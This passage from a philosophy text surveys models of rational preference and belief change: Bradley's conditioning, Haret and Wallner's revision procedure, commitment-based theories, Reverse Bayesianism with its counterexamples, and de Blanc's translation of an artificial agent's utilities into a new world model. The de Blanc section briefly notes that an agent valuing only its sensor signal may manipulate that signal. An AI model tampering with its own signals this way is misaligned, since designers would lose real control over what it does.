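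His rule of generalized conditioning covers less certain news and also changes of desire. We begin with a partition, a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Some experience changes the agent's credences in these propositions, or their desirabilities, or both. Writing P and Des for her old credences and desirabilities and P\* and Des\* for her new ones, we then have, for any proposition X,

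P\*(X) = Σᵢ P(X | Eᵢ) · P\*(Eᵢ)

Des\*(X) = Σᵢ [Des(X and Eᵢ) + Des\*(Eᵢ) − Des(Eᵢ)] · P\*(Eᵢ | X).

The first formula holds fixed her credence in X given each member of the partition. The second holds fixed the difference between the desirability of X together with Eᵢ and the desirability of Eᵢ alone. Bradley calls this invariance "rigidity". So if company becomes less desirable by some amount, every way of having company becomes less desirable by the same amount.

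For example, suppose the outgoing person who loses her taste for company after a letter about a death is choosing between a café and a library. The partition has two members, having company and being alone. Before the letter, she thinks she is equally likely to go to either place, and puts the chance of company at 0.8 in the café and 0.2 in the library. Her old desirabilities, invented for illustration, are as follows.

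| | Company | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 9 | 0 |
| Library | 4 | 5 |

The café has a desirability of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2, and the library has 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.8, so she prefers the café. Her credence that she is in the café given that she has company is also 0.8, so company as such has a desirability of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8. By the same method, being alone has a desirability of 4.

Suppose the letter lowers the desirability of company from 8 to 2 and changes nothing else in the partition. Company in the café falls from 9 to 3, and company in the library falls from 4 to −2. The café is now worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and the library is worth 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 5 = 3.6. She now prefers the library, although she learned nothing about either place from the letter. Her conditional preferences have not changed, so she would still rather have company in the café than in the library,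 by the same margin of 5. If the letter had also made her unable to bear the noise of cafés, that margin would have changed, and we would have to start from a finer partition that separates company in a café from company elsewhere.

The letter may also lead her to expect her friends to stay away, lowering her credence in having company from 0.5 to 0.2. By the first formula, her credence that she will go to the café becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Her credence that she would have company there becomes 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The café is now worth only 1.5, and the library about 4.6.

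Oddly, her credence in going to the café fell from 0.5 to 0.32 before she had compared her options, merely because her old credences linked cafés with company. It would be more natural for her to leave open where she will go and lower the chance of company in each place. Bradley recognizes this kind of problem, because credences about what I will do and about what will follow do not always vary independently. If I come to think that the bus will make me late, for example, I may become less likely to take it. He concludes that we should treat the various forms of conditioning as tools in what Jeffrey called "the art of judgement" rather than as rules of inductive logic.

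The desirability formula also subtracts an old desirability from a new one, so the two must be on the same scale. In the example, we stipulated a common scale by saying that the desirability of being alone stayed at 4. Her rankings before and after the letter would not establish a common scale.

A more important limitation is that the rule by itself does not exclude any change. Grüne-Yanoff cites a result of Bradley's that, for any old and new pairs of credences and desirabilities, there is a partition on which generalized conditioning takes the agent from the old pair to the new one. Someone who woke up with all her preferences reversed for no reason would also fit the rule, given a fine enough partition. We can use the rule to criticize her only if we know where her change began. If it began with company and nothing else, she would be making a mistake if she now ranked company in the library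 above company in the café. But to be sure that it began there, we would need evidence other than her new preferences.

### Grüne-Yanoff's criticisms of Bradley

Grüne-Yanoff makes four criticisms of this model, all about pure preference changes, in which no belief changes. First, he finds it unrealistic because it starts by assigning desirabilities across a whole partition, whereas a preference change often starts with a single comparison. For example, his favourite lunch spot has 23 items on its menu. If he discovers one day that his preference between two of them has changed, he wants to know what this implies for the rest, but the model requires him to have settled the desirabilities of all 23 first. His second criticism, which follows from the first, is that the model leaves out an important part of preference change, namely how one reversal spreads through a ranking. For the diner,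 a partition into A, B and C leaves all three new rankings open.

We can partly answer both criticisms by choosing a coarser partition. If the Afghan menu disappointed the diner, we can divide her possibilities into eating at A and eating elsewhere, then lower the desirability of A and leave that of eating elsewhere alone. By rigidity, B and C keep their desirabilities, so B stays above C, and any value that puts A below C gives the ranking B, C, A. If instead the Chinese menu delighted her, we can divide the possibilities into C and not C and raise C above A, which gives C, A, B. Hansson's priority index gives the same rankings, and she needs the same information to use it. So the two methods disagree only if she has reassessed both restaurants, in which case Hansson excludes C, B, A and Bradley does not.

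His third criticism is that the model ignores relevant information the agent already has about how similar the possible new rankings are to her old one and where her old preferences had gaps. Similarity is relevant only if we accept conservatism, so that half of the criticism gives someone who rejects conservatism no reason to object to the model. The point about gaps is stronger. Suppose two diners both prefer A to B and B to C. One also prefers A to C, while the other has never compared the two. Both come to prefer C to B, and later B to A. The diner who had compared A with C must now give up either that preference or her new one for C over B. The other can keep both new preferences without giving up anything further.

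Bradley can represent an agent with unsettled preferences by a set of pairs of credence and desirability functions, much as Hansson uses a set of relations. But any desirability function that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so he cannot represent the second diner. He could reply that her other two preferences commit her to A over C, whether or not she has thought about it. That is true if her preferences have to be transitive, but many theorists require only that she could fill the gaps in them consistently, which she could. On that weaker requirement, Grüne-Yanoff has described a rational agent whom Bradley's model leaves out.

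The last criticism is that the model may give misleading advice if we add a measure of similarity to it. A measure that counts reassigned alternatives treats B, C, D, A as a minimal change, and one that adds up changes in desirability cannot distinguish between the diner's three options. But Grüne-Yanoff added these measures to Bradley's model. Bradley could instead derive a ranking from each desirability function and count the pairs that change. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that this is possible in principle but sets it aside because Bradley defines revision on the functions. That seems a weak reason if counting pairs gives better advice.

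Grüne-Yanoff also admits some weaknesses in Hansson's approach. It cannot easily represent reasons that link one preference to another, such as "if I stop preferring A to B, I should also stop preferring B to C". It deals poorly with preferences for things as means, and it does not represent how strongly an agent wants or believes something. The diner with a new taste for light meals illustrates the first weakness, and the smoker illustrates the second.

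### Ranking the comparisons

Hansson's index marks which alternatives an experience has loosened. Another way to break ties is to ask which of her old comparisons matters more to the agent. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, start from a complete ranking without ties and new information that the agent must accept, whatever its source. They assume that she explicitly compared only neighbours in her old ranking and inferred the rest. The diner, for example, directly ranked A over B and B over C, and inferred A over C.

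She now revises as follows:

1. Accept the new preference, and keep every old comparison that does not conflict with it.
2. Go through the remaining direct comparisons from the most to the least important, keeping each one that does not create a cycle.
3. If several are equally important, keep all of them or none.
4. Infer whatever follows by transitivity.

If A over B is more important to the diner than B over C, she ranks them C, A, B. If B over C is more important, she ranks them B, C, A. If they are equally important, she drops both and keeps only C over A.

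Haret and Wallner also list conditions that a method of revision should meet. The result should consist of the new information, some of the old direct comparisons and whatever follows from these. It should retain everything that was not in dispute. If the agent revises by one piece of information and can then consistently add a second, the result should be the same as if she had revised by both at once. They prove that a method meets these conditions exactly when it follows the procedure above for some ranking of the comparisons. A stricter version of the conditions, under which the agent always keeps at least one direct comparison, corresponds to a ranking without ties.

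The theorem needs a restriction on the last condition. Suppose an agent ranks A, B, C, D, and her direct comparisons, from most to least important to her, are A over B, B over C, and C over D. If she has to accept D over A, she can keep the first two comparisons but must drop C over D. If she has to accept both D over A and C over A, she can no longer keep both A over B and B over C. She drops B over C, which lets her keep C over D, though she would have lost it by accepting the two pieces of information in turn. This is not irrational, so Haret and Wallner apply the condition only to pieces of information that they call coordinated. Roughly, this means that the second does not rule out combinations of old comparisons that the first left possible.

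As with the representation theorems for utility, we can work backwards from an agent's choices to learn which preferences matter more to her. For example, to compare A over B with C over D, we can ask what she would give up if she had to accept both B over C and D over A. All four preferences together form a cycle, so she cannot keep both A over B and C over D. If her answers in many such cases meet the conditions, a single ranking of her preferences will explain them all. An agent who keeps A over B in one case and gives it up in a similar one may be choosing arbitrarily, and a judge can test for this.

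But the test concerns how the agent would revise one ranking in response to different information, so she can in principle pass or fail it on a single day, and it does not link her attitudes at different times. The model also assigns each ranking its own order of importance, and does not require the order for her new ranking to resemble the order for her old one. Where two comparisons tie, the revised ranking may have gaps, and the procedure has no rule for revising a ranking with gaps.

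The diner's complete reversal, C, B, A, fails the condition on what a result may contain. It keeps neither A over B nor B over C, and C over A alone implies nothing about where B belongs. Haret and Wallner consider it unjustified to add a comparison that is neither given directly nor implied by the comparisons the agent ends up accepting from the two sources. This is reasonable if the new preference is all she has to go on. But the diner who now wants light meals has a further reason for the reversal, which the model omits because it ignores where the new preference came from. Haret and Wallner aim only to ensure that the agent chooses coherently, not to say which choice is right.

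### Does the preference have to change at all?

In all these models the agent has already acquired a new preference or desirability. Strohmaier and Messerli ask when an experience should lead to such a change. In their example, Doyle and Paris are medical students with equally strong preferences for medicine over physics. Both see a patient die. They already knew that patients die, and the experience is equally intense for both, but Doyle switches to physics while Paris stays in medicine.

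Their commitment-based theory explains the difference by how robust each preference is, which they distinguish from its strength. A fickle lover may want someone passionately and want someone else two days later. Most of us would not do much to have $1,010 in the bank rather than $1,000, but only something like a conversion to a religion of poverty would reverse that preference. They represent the agent's commitment to each preference by a number. They represent an experience by the preferences it suggests and a number for its intensity.

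On this theory, an agent who changes preferences adopts the consistent ranking that fits the experience while giving up the smallest total of commitments. The change occurs only if the intensity of the experience exceeds that total. Suppose that the death has an intensity of 7 and suggests preferring physics to medicine, and that this is the only preference at stake. If Doyle's commitment to medicine over physics is 6 and Paris's is 8, then he changes his preference and she does not.

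Suppose the diner's commitments are 3 to A over B, 1 to B over C and 2 to A over C. If she moves to C, A, B, she gives up the last two, for a total of 3. She would give up 5 by moving to B, C, A and 6 by moving to C, B, A, so she has no tie to break. An experience of intensity 4 that suggests C over A will therefore move her to C, A, B, while one of intensity 2 will leave her ranking as it was. In Hansson's model, the experience determines which alternatives are loose, whereas commitments belong to the agent and can differ between people who have had the same experience.

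The theory requires comparing the intensity of an experience with the strength of a commitment, and Strohmaier and Messerli assume for simplicity that both lie on one ratio scale. They suggest that levels such as high, medium and low would also do, and that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience could serve as a rough measure of its intensity. They acknowledge that whether people have such commitments is an open empirical question. We also need to measure commitment independently of whether the agent changes. If our only evidence that Doyle's commitment was below 7 is that he switched, the theory will fit whatever he does. Dietrich and List offer a different account, in which such changes come from a shift in the properties that motivate the agent.

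The theory is plausible enough as an account of how people change. Strohmaier and Messerli also give it a normative reading, on which a rational agent changes her preferences only in response to a sufficiently intense experience. But an intense experience may be a poor reason to change a preference. A violent storm during a flight could put someone off flying for good, even if she learned nothing new about its comforts or dangers. The theory would count her change as rational if the experience was intense enough.

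It is also not clear that changing in response to a milder experience would be irrational. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that if a paper cut were enough to make a student reconsider her choice of degree, she would never finish one. This is a good argument against changing one's mind constantly. But if Paris had switched to physics after the patient's death, despite a commitment of 8, she would have changed her mind only once and could still have finished a physics degree.

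## Carry old preferences over to a new set of possibilities

The methods in the last section revise a ranking of alternatives the agent already had in mind. If she thinks of something new, she must also decide where it ranks, and her old ranking may not help. The economist Kelvin Lancaster complained in 1966 that the theory of consumer choice was "particularly helpless" about new goods. The theory replaced a consumer's old utility function with a completely new one, so even a full record of her preferences among the old goods gave no information about her preferences once the new good appeared.

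Getting such information requires a premise that links the old preferences to the new ones. Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed several such premises in *Reverse Bayesianism* and proved what follows from them.

### Where the new possibilities come from

Most theories of choice take the possible states of the world as given. Karni and Vierø build them from the acts and consequences that the agent has in mind. A state settles which consequence each act would have. Suppose the beachgoer can go to the beach or stay at home, and the only consequences she thinks of are a good day and a dull one. There are then four states: both acts would give her a good day, neither would, only the beach would, or only staying at home would. Her possibilities can change in three ways:

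- She thinks of a new consequence, such as getting lost in mist. Each act now has three conceivable consequences, so there are nine states, the old four and five new ones.
- She thinks of a new act, such as going to the cinema, which could also give her a good day or a dull one. Each old state divides in two, so there are eight.
- She discovers a new link. She had thought of an act and of a consequence, but had ruled out that the one could lead to the other. The list of states stays the same, but some that had credence 0 now seem possible.

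As an example of a new link, Karni and Vierø mention the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and about the fever, but not that the bowls could contribute to the fever.

The agent can rule out some conceivable states. If nobody can get lost in mist at home, the beachgoer gives credence 0 to the three states in which staying at home has that consequence, which leaves six. The model also assumes that she can rank all bets, where a bet is any assignment of consequences, or lotteries over consequences, to states. Nobody will ever offer her most of these bets, but her ranking of them reveals her credences.

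### The axioms that link old and new preferences

At each stage, the agent's preferences over bets satisfy axioms much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so she maximizes expected utility before the discovery and after it. These axioms do not relate the two stages to each other. For the discovery of a new consequence, Karni and Vierø add two that do:

- Invariant risk preferences: she ranks lotteries over the old consequences just as she did before.
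- Awareness consistency: take any two bets on the old states, and extend them to the new states so that there they both yield the same thing. She ranks the extended bets just as she ranked the original ones.

For a new act, they replace awareness consistency with an axiom that tells the agent to treat the states that an old state has split into, taken together, as she treated the old state. For a new link, they keep awareness consistency but count as "new" the states that used to have credence 0.

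Reverse Bayesianism follows in a few steps. We write P for her old credences, P⁺ for her new ones, and U for her utilities, which can stay the same for old consequences because of invariant risk preferences. Before the discovery, she prefers a bet f to a bet g if

Σ P(s) · U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) · U(g(s)),

where the sums run over the old states. Afterwards, the new states add the same amount to the expected utility of both extended bets, so these amounts cancel. She prefers the extended f to the extended g if

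Σ P⁺(s) · U(f(s)) > Σ P⁺(s) · U(g(s)),

where the sums again run over the old states only. By awareness consistency, the two comparisons must agree for every pair of bets. But in this theory only one credence function fits a complete ranking of bets. So if we scale up her new credences in the old states until they add up to 1, they must equal her old credences:

P(s) = P⁺(s) / P⁺(one of the old states obtains).

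The ratio between the agent's credences in any two old states therefore stays the same, a principle called Reverse Bayesianism. When an agent conditionalizes, she moves credence from the states she has ruled out to the remaining ones, in proportion to the credence each already has. Here she moves credence from the old states to the new ones, reducing each old state's credence by the same proportion.

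Suppose someone at first considers only sun and cloud, and gives each a credence of 0.5. She is indifferent between winning a prize if it is sunny and winning the same prize if it is cloudy. Then she thinks of mist. We extend both bets so that neither pays out in mist, and by awareness consistency she is still indifferent between them. Her credences in sun and cloud must therefore still be equal. If she gives mist a credence of 0.2, she must give sun and cloud 0.4 each. Conditional on sun or cloud, her credence in each is then 0.4/0.8, which is her old credence of 0.5. If she instead gave sun 0.5 and cloud 0.3, she would prefer the bet on sun, which would violate awareness consistency.

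### What the model settles about the beach

The model doesn't require her to give mist a credence of 0.2. She could choose 0.01 or 0.9, as long as sun and cloud share the rest equally. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify an agent's starting credences either. In both cases we have to learn some credences from her choices, and can then use the theory to work out others. That is a fair reply, but an agent who fears mist unreasonably can still satisfy every axiom.

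The model determines more about utilities. In the example from the first section, a sunny beach has a utility of 10, a clouded beach 2 and a day at home 5. She is therefore indifferent between a day at home and a lottery with a 3/8 chance of a sunny beach and a 5/8 chance of a clouded one. Under invariant risk preferences, she must still be indifferent after she thinks of mist, so we can keep the same three utilities.

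But the model does not determine the utility of the beach in mist. Before she thought of mist, going to the beach had an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, and she preferred it to staying at home. Now its expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.8, plus 0.2 times the utility of a misty beach, while staying at home still has a utility of 5. She should go to the beach if a misty beach is worth more than 1 to her and stay at home if it is worth less. If she had given mist a credence of 0.5, the threshold would be 4. So the axioms allow her to keep her preference for the beach or reverse it, depending on a utility that her old preferences do not determine.

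This always happens when the discovery is a new consequence. In Karni and Vierø's model, mist adds a state only if it would give some act a consequence that was not on her list, since otherwise the model already included that pattern of consequences. When she discovers a new act or a new link, all the consequences are old, so her utilities are fixed and only her credences remain open. In a later model, Karni and Vierø (2016) let an agent who expects discoveries assign a utility to consequences she cannot yet imagine. The beachgoer did this from the start when she gave her catch-all a utility of 3.

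### Agreement is an assumption of the model

Karni and Vierø prove that an agent's old and new preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when she maximizes expected utility at both stages, her utilities for old consequences agree, and her credences keep their ratios. The theorem doesn't show that rational preferences must agree in these ways, because the linking axioms already assume this agreement. Suppose thinking of mist put our agent off beaches altogether, so that she now prefers a day at home even to a sunny beach. She violates invariant risk preferences, but the theorem gives no reason to think she has made a mistake.

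Karni and Vierø compare awareness consistency with Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that an agent's ranking of two acts should not depend on what happens in states where both acts have the same consequence. Someone who accepts this principle need not accept awareness consistency, because the principle constrains only preferences held at the same time. An agent can satisfy it on both Monday and Tuesday and still rank the same two bets differently on the two days.

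Karni and Vierø (2013) showed in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* that Reverse Bayesianism does not depend on expected utility theory. The agent need only use her credences to turn every bet into a lottery and then rank the lotteries in an orderly way. The linking axiom is also weaker, preserving only her comparisons between a bet that pays out in one old state and a lottery with known chances over the same prizes. She must still keep the ratios between her credences, but her ranking of other bets may reverse, even conditional on the old states, because in this model it can depend on what both bets would yield in the new states.

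### Bradley's rigid extension

Bradley has proposed a similar rule within Jeffrey's theory. He calls it rigid extension, and it covers desirabilities as well as credences. We write T for the proposition that one of the old possibilities obtains, which in the example is "it will be sunny or clouded". The agent used to be certain of T and now is not. For any old proposition X, the rule for credences is

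P⁺(X | T) = P(X).

The counterpart for desirabilities uses the differences that Bradley also holds fixed in his rule for revision:

Des⁺(X and T) − Des⁺(T) = Des(X) − Des(T).

In the example, the beach used to be better than home by 1. The rule requires it to still be better by 1 if there is no mist. If the agent gives a misty beach a utility of 0, the beach is now worth 4.8 and home 5, so she stays at home. But she has kept her old preference in the sense that matters to Bradley, because she would still choose the beach if she were sure there would be no mist.

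This suggests that a judge should compare Monday's preference between beach and home with Tuesday's preference supposing that one of Monday's possibilities holds, rather than with Tuesday's overall preference. If the agent would now stay home even when promised that it will be either sunny or cloudy, mist alone cannot explain the switch, and the judge should look for another change in her beliefs or tastes.

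The test works less well for refinement. If the agent has only divided her old possibilities more finely, T is still certain, and the rule requires the differences in desirability between all her old propositions to stay the same. In the rent-or-buy example, the thought that interest rates might rise could then never put you off buying. Requiring you to keep the old value would be reasonable if you had interest rates at the back of your mind when you valued buying, but strange if you had not.

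### Counterexamples to Reverse Bayesianism

Similar problems arise for credences. Karni and Vierø's rule concerns states, the finest possibilities the agent distinguishes in their model. Philosophers have asked whether the ratios between her credences in other propositions should also stay the same. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson state the general rule for pairs of basic propositions that the agent takes to exclude each other. Basic propositions are those without words like "not" and "or".

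Mahtani's case of the singer in the shower refutes this general rule. You give a credence of 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 1/2 to "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires the landlord to remain as likely as Bob, and also as likely as a tenant. So a tenant must be as likely as Bob, which leaves a credence of 0 for the other tenant you have just thought of. Karni and Vierø's narrower rule avoids this result, because "a tenant is singing" is no longer one of the finest possibilities. You could give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, just as with sun, cloud and mist.

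Steele and Stefánsson give three further examples, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In the first, nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, but nobody had thought of special relativity. When physicists learned of the theory and accepted it, they became much more confident that the measured speed is always the same.

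In the second, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you, and you become less suspicious. Suppose your credence was 0.9 in an affair and 0.1 in friendship, and you now give the party a credence of 0.5. People who secretly plan a party together are friends, so the party adds to your credence in friendship. If your credences in the other possibilities shrink in proportion, you end up with 0.45 for an affair and 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 for friendship. The ratio of the two credences has changed from 9:1 to 9:11.

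The third example is a refinement. You are going to a cinema that will show either a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German, neither of which you speak well. It occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller. For example, your credence in a thriller might start at 0.5. If you then gave easy language a credence of 0.9, and a thriller a credence of 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, your credence in a thriller would rise to (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.66.

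### How a defender might reply

A defender can reply, as with the tenants, that growing awareness replaces the old propositions with new ones. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, because their examples seem as genuine as any other cases of awareness growth.

A second reply is that you are correcting sloppy reasoning in the cinema example, since you already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a thriller from the start. But the owner's simple-mindedness had no bearing on genre until you considered that films differ in how difficult their language is. Steele and Stefánsson add that even if you discover a flaw in your earlier credences, it is hard to see why you should preserve the ratios between them.

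The reply I find hardest to dismiss would weaken the rule even if it succeeded. It treats each example as two events. First your awareness grows, and all the ratios stay the same. Then you notice that the new possibility is relevant to the old ones, and you revise your credences in an ordinary way.

Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second event would be odd and spontaneous, since nothing new happens to prompt it. This is right about the party but less so about relativity, where physicists also had experiments and arguments to persuade them. Another problem with the two-event view is that any change in credences could consist of growth in awareness that keeps the ratios and a revision that alters them, so Reverse Bayesianism would never rule out anyone's final credences.

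Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between two credences stays the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. This makes Reverse Bayesianism a useful default for a judge. If the beachgoer thinks of mist and then considers cloud more likely than sun, the judge can ask why. The beachgoer might answer that misty places tend to be damp, which would be a good reason.

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* gives a different kind of counterexample, in which the new possibilities bring no evidence. You know nothing about the politics of your friend Jan and give a credence of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. Then you learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You now give each of the four positions 1/4, because you would have done so if you had known of all four from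 the start. This makes you think Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, although you used to think these equally likely.

This example is less persuasive than the party example. If you reasoned the same way about ten kinds of liberal, your credence that Jan is a liberal would rise to 10/12, merely because someone had drawn finer distinctions. Pettigrew anticipates the objection that kinds of liberal belong on a lower level than liberals and conservatives. He replies that in politics the levels are in dispute and are weak evidence of how common a position is. That may excuse dividing your credence equally among the four, but it doesn't show that keeping 1/3 for each of the old positions would be less reasonable.

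### Awareness Rigidity

In the party example, an affair is still nine times as likely as friendship on the supposition that there is no party. This suggests a weaker rule, which requires such conditional credences to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson call it Awareness Rigidity and identify it with the credence half of Bradley's rigid extension. Awareness Rigidity does not entail Reverse Bayesianism when an agent's possibilities expand, because a new possibility may fall under one of the old propositions and not the other, as the party falls under friendship.

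In the cinema example, though, Awareness Rigidity is no weaker than Reverse Bayesianism. You have only divided your old possibilities, so you are still certain that one of them is true, and the rule requires you to keep all your old credences, including 0.5 in a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject the rule in cases of refinement. They leave open whether someone whose possibilities expand could rationally violate it.

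It seems she could. The idea of a party might remind you that people keep secrets for harmless reasons, and you might then think an affair less likely even supposing there is no party. A defender could say this reminder is a separate thought, which refines your possibilities by distinguishing harmless from harmful secrets. But both thoughts came from the same remark, and it would be hard to say which credences each should affect.

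This is close to Steele and Stefánsson's own diagnosis. Conditionalization works because we can separate the credences that the evidence changes from those it leaves alone. They argue that awareness growth allows no such separation, because every possibility in the agent's new set differs from every possibility in her old one. That argument depends on modeling each possibility as an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic proposition the agent has in mind. On that model, any new proposition changes every possibility, even if it is irrelevant to the matter at hand, so the examples are better evidence against the rule than this argument is.

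Schipper (2025) shows how an agent could change the ratios between her credences in an orderly way. She has several credence functions, trusts some more than others, and uses the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she updates each function by Reverse Bayesianism and also updates her confidence in each. She may then trust a different function most, so the ratios between the credences she acts on may change even though the ratios within each function did not. Even slight doubt about her original credences can be enough for this to happen. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the original model in another way, by allowing a discovery to rule out old states as well.

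### Do the arguments for conditionalization extend to awareness growth?

Pettigrew also asks whether six standard arguments for conditionalization support any rule for awareness growth. The arguments differ in whether they concern the plans an agent should make or what she should do when the evidence arrives, and in whether they appeal to the practical results of her choices or the accuracy of her credences. All six support conditionalization when she gains evidence, but they support three different norms when her awareness grows.

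Peter Brown's argument for conditionalizing leads to the most permissive norm when it is applied to growing awareness. An agent who plans how to respond to evidence can work out, for each way the world might be, what she would learn, what she would then believe and how well she would choose. By her present credences, planning to conditionalize has the highest expected utility. But her present possibilities do not specify how her awareness will grow, so she cannot calculate the expected utility of a plan for responding to that growth. The argument then places no constraint on how she responds, a result Pettigrew calls Anything Goes. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's argument from accuracy runs into the same problem.

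One could try to rescue Brown's argument by evaluating the plans with credences that extend the agent's present ones to the new possibilities. This would imply that she should keep her old credences. But Pettigrew points out that the attempt begs the question, because the dispute is about whether she should judge by an extension of her old credences.

The second norm, the Weak Reflection Principle, requires an agent's present credences to be a weighted average of those she might adopt under her plan. David Lewis's betting argument for conditionalization supports this norm, as does a similar argument from accuracy. Pettigrew thinks the norm constrains agents very little. Suppose you give credence 1/2 each to Jan's being on the left and on the right. You plan to lower your credence that she is on the left to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12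 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. Nothing explains either change, but the two new credences average to 1/2, so the plan satisfies the norm. For any single change an agent makes, one can invent another that would have balanced it.

The third norm, Conservatism, requires an agent to keep all her old credences. For refinement, we can derive it from an argument by Dmitri Gallow that she should adopt the credences she expects to be most accurate, ignoring the possibilities her evidence has ruled out. When her awareness grows without new evidence, she rules nothing out. On the standard measures of accuracy, an agent with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any others, so she should keep her old ones. Pettigrew considers Conservatism implausibly strict. If the agent who gave sun and cloud 0.5 each had to keep those credences, she could give mist no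 credence.

He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new awareness much less than our response to new evidence. His arguments concern only credences, and the accuracy arguments have no obvious counterpart for utilities.

### Laboratory evidence

Experimental economists have tested whether people follow Reverse Bayesianism. In one of two experiments, participants watched random draws from an urn and estimated how likely each outcome was. The experimenters then showed them an outcome they could not have foreseen and compared the ratios between their estimates before and after. Participants did not systematically deviate from Reverse Bayesianism in either experiment, though they violated ordinary Bayesian updating in familiar ways. They also tended not to expect outcomes they had neither seen nor heard about.

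These results only weakly support the rule, even as a description of what people do. Drawing an unexpected colour from an urn is normally irrelevant to how the familiar colours compare, so we would expect the ratios to stay the same on Steele and Stefánsson's view too. A better test would use cases like the surprise party, where the two views disagree.

### Translating utilities into a new ontology

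All the rules so far assume that the old possibilities still exist in the new set, perhaps divided, but after a change of ontology they may not. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model of the world, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a clear goal.

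De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old utilities into its new model. Defining utilities over the agent's sensory inputs would avoid the need for translation, since those inputs are the same whatever model the agent adopts. He rejects this option because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and an agent that cares only about a signal may try to manipulate it.

His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's tables are T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models must have the same possible actions and sensor readings.

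The translation uses two maps. The first, φ, takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The second, which de Blanc writes φ⁻¹ though it need not be an exact inverse, goes from old states to new ones. He wants the maps to depend on how the models behave, not on what their states are called. If the models have exactly the same structure, the maps should match their states one to one, and if the structures are nearly the same, the maps should come close to doing so.

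To test a pair of maps, we start in a state of the new model and use φ to find the corresponding old states. We then use the old model to predict what some action would do, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. We also run the test in the other direction, and check that corresponding states give similar sensor readings. Following his description in words, the best maps are those that minimize

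Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states. It measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and is 0 when they are the same. The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which would give the tables the wrong dimensions to multiply.

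Once we have φ, the utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds, weighted by their probabilities:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U₀(old state).

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc used a simple search program that starts from random maps and makes repeated small improvements. The program got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column shows what the same map would imply if the agent had wanted to be on the second square.

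| New square | Corresponding old squares | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, which seems the natural answer. But this is an easy test, because each end of the corridor has its own sensor reading. Matching the readings alone would pair the left ends, pair the right ends and send the middle squares to middle squares. Every such map gives the right end a utility of 1 and the other squares 0. Comparing the effects of actions, as the method also does, matters only for the middle squares, where all the utilities are 0.

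De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true at the ends, but a round trip from the new middle square returns there with a probability of only 0.276. An agent that had cared about the middle squares would have lost some of the distinctions its preferences depended on.

### Is the translation a rational requirement?

De Blanc does not claim that it is. He calls his method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers another answer for the corridor, though he thinks it stretches plausibility. Because the corridor is longer than the agent thought, the agent might go to the fourth square, which is one step short of the right end but as far from the left end as its old goal was. This would be the correct translation if the agent had wanted to be three steps from the left end, but the fifth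 square would be correct if it had wanted to be at the end of the corridor. The old utilities and the two models are the same in both cases, so the method must give the same answer for both.

The same difficulty arose with Bob and the tenants, and reasons would help here too. But when a preference rests on no further reason, the method must assume that an agent should value a new state as much as the old states that behave like it. De Blanc's conditions on the maps do not support that assumption. We can use them to find the old state that most resembles a new one, on the ground that both models describe the same reality, but they do not establish whether the agent should care about the resemblance.

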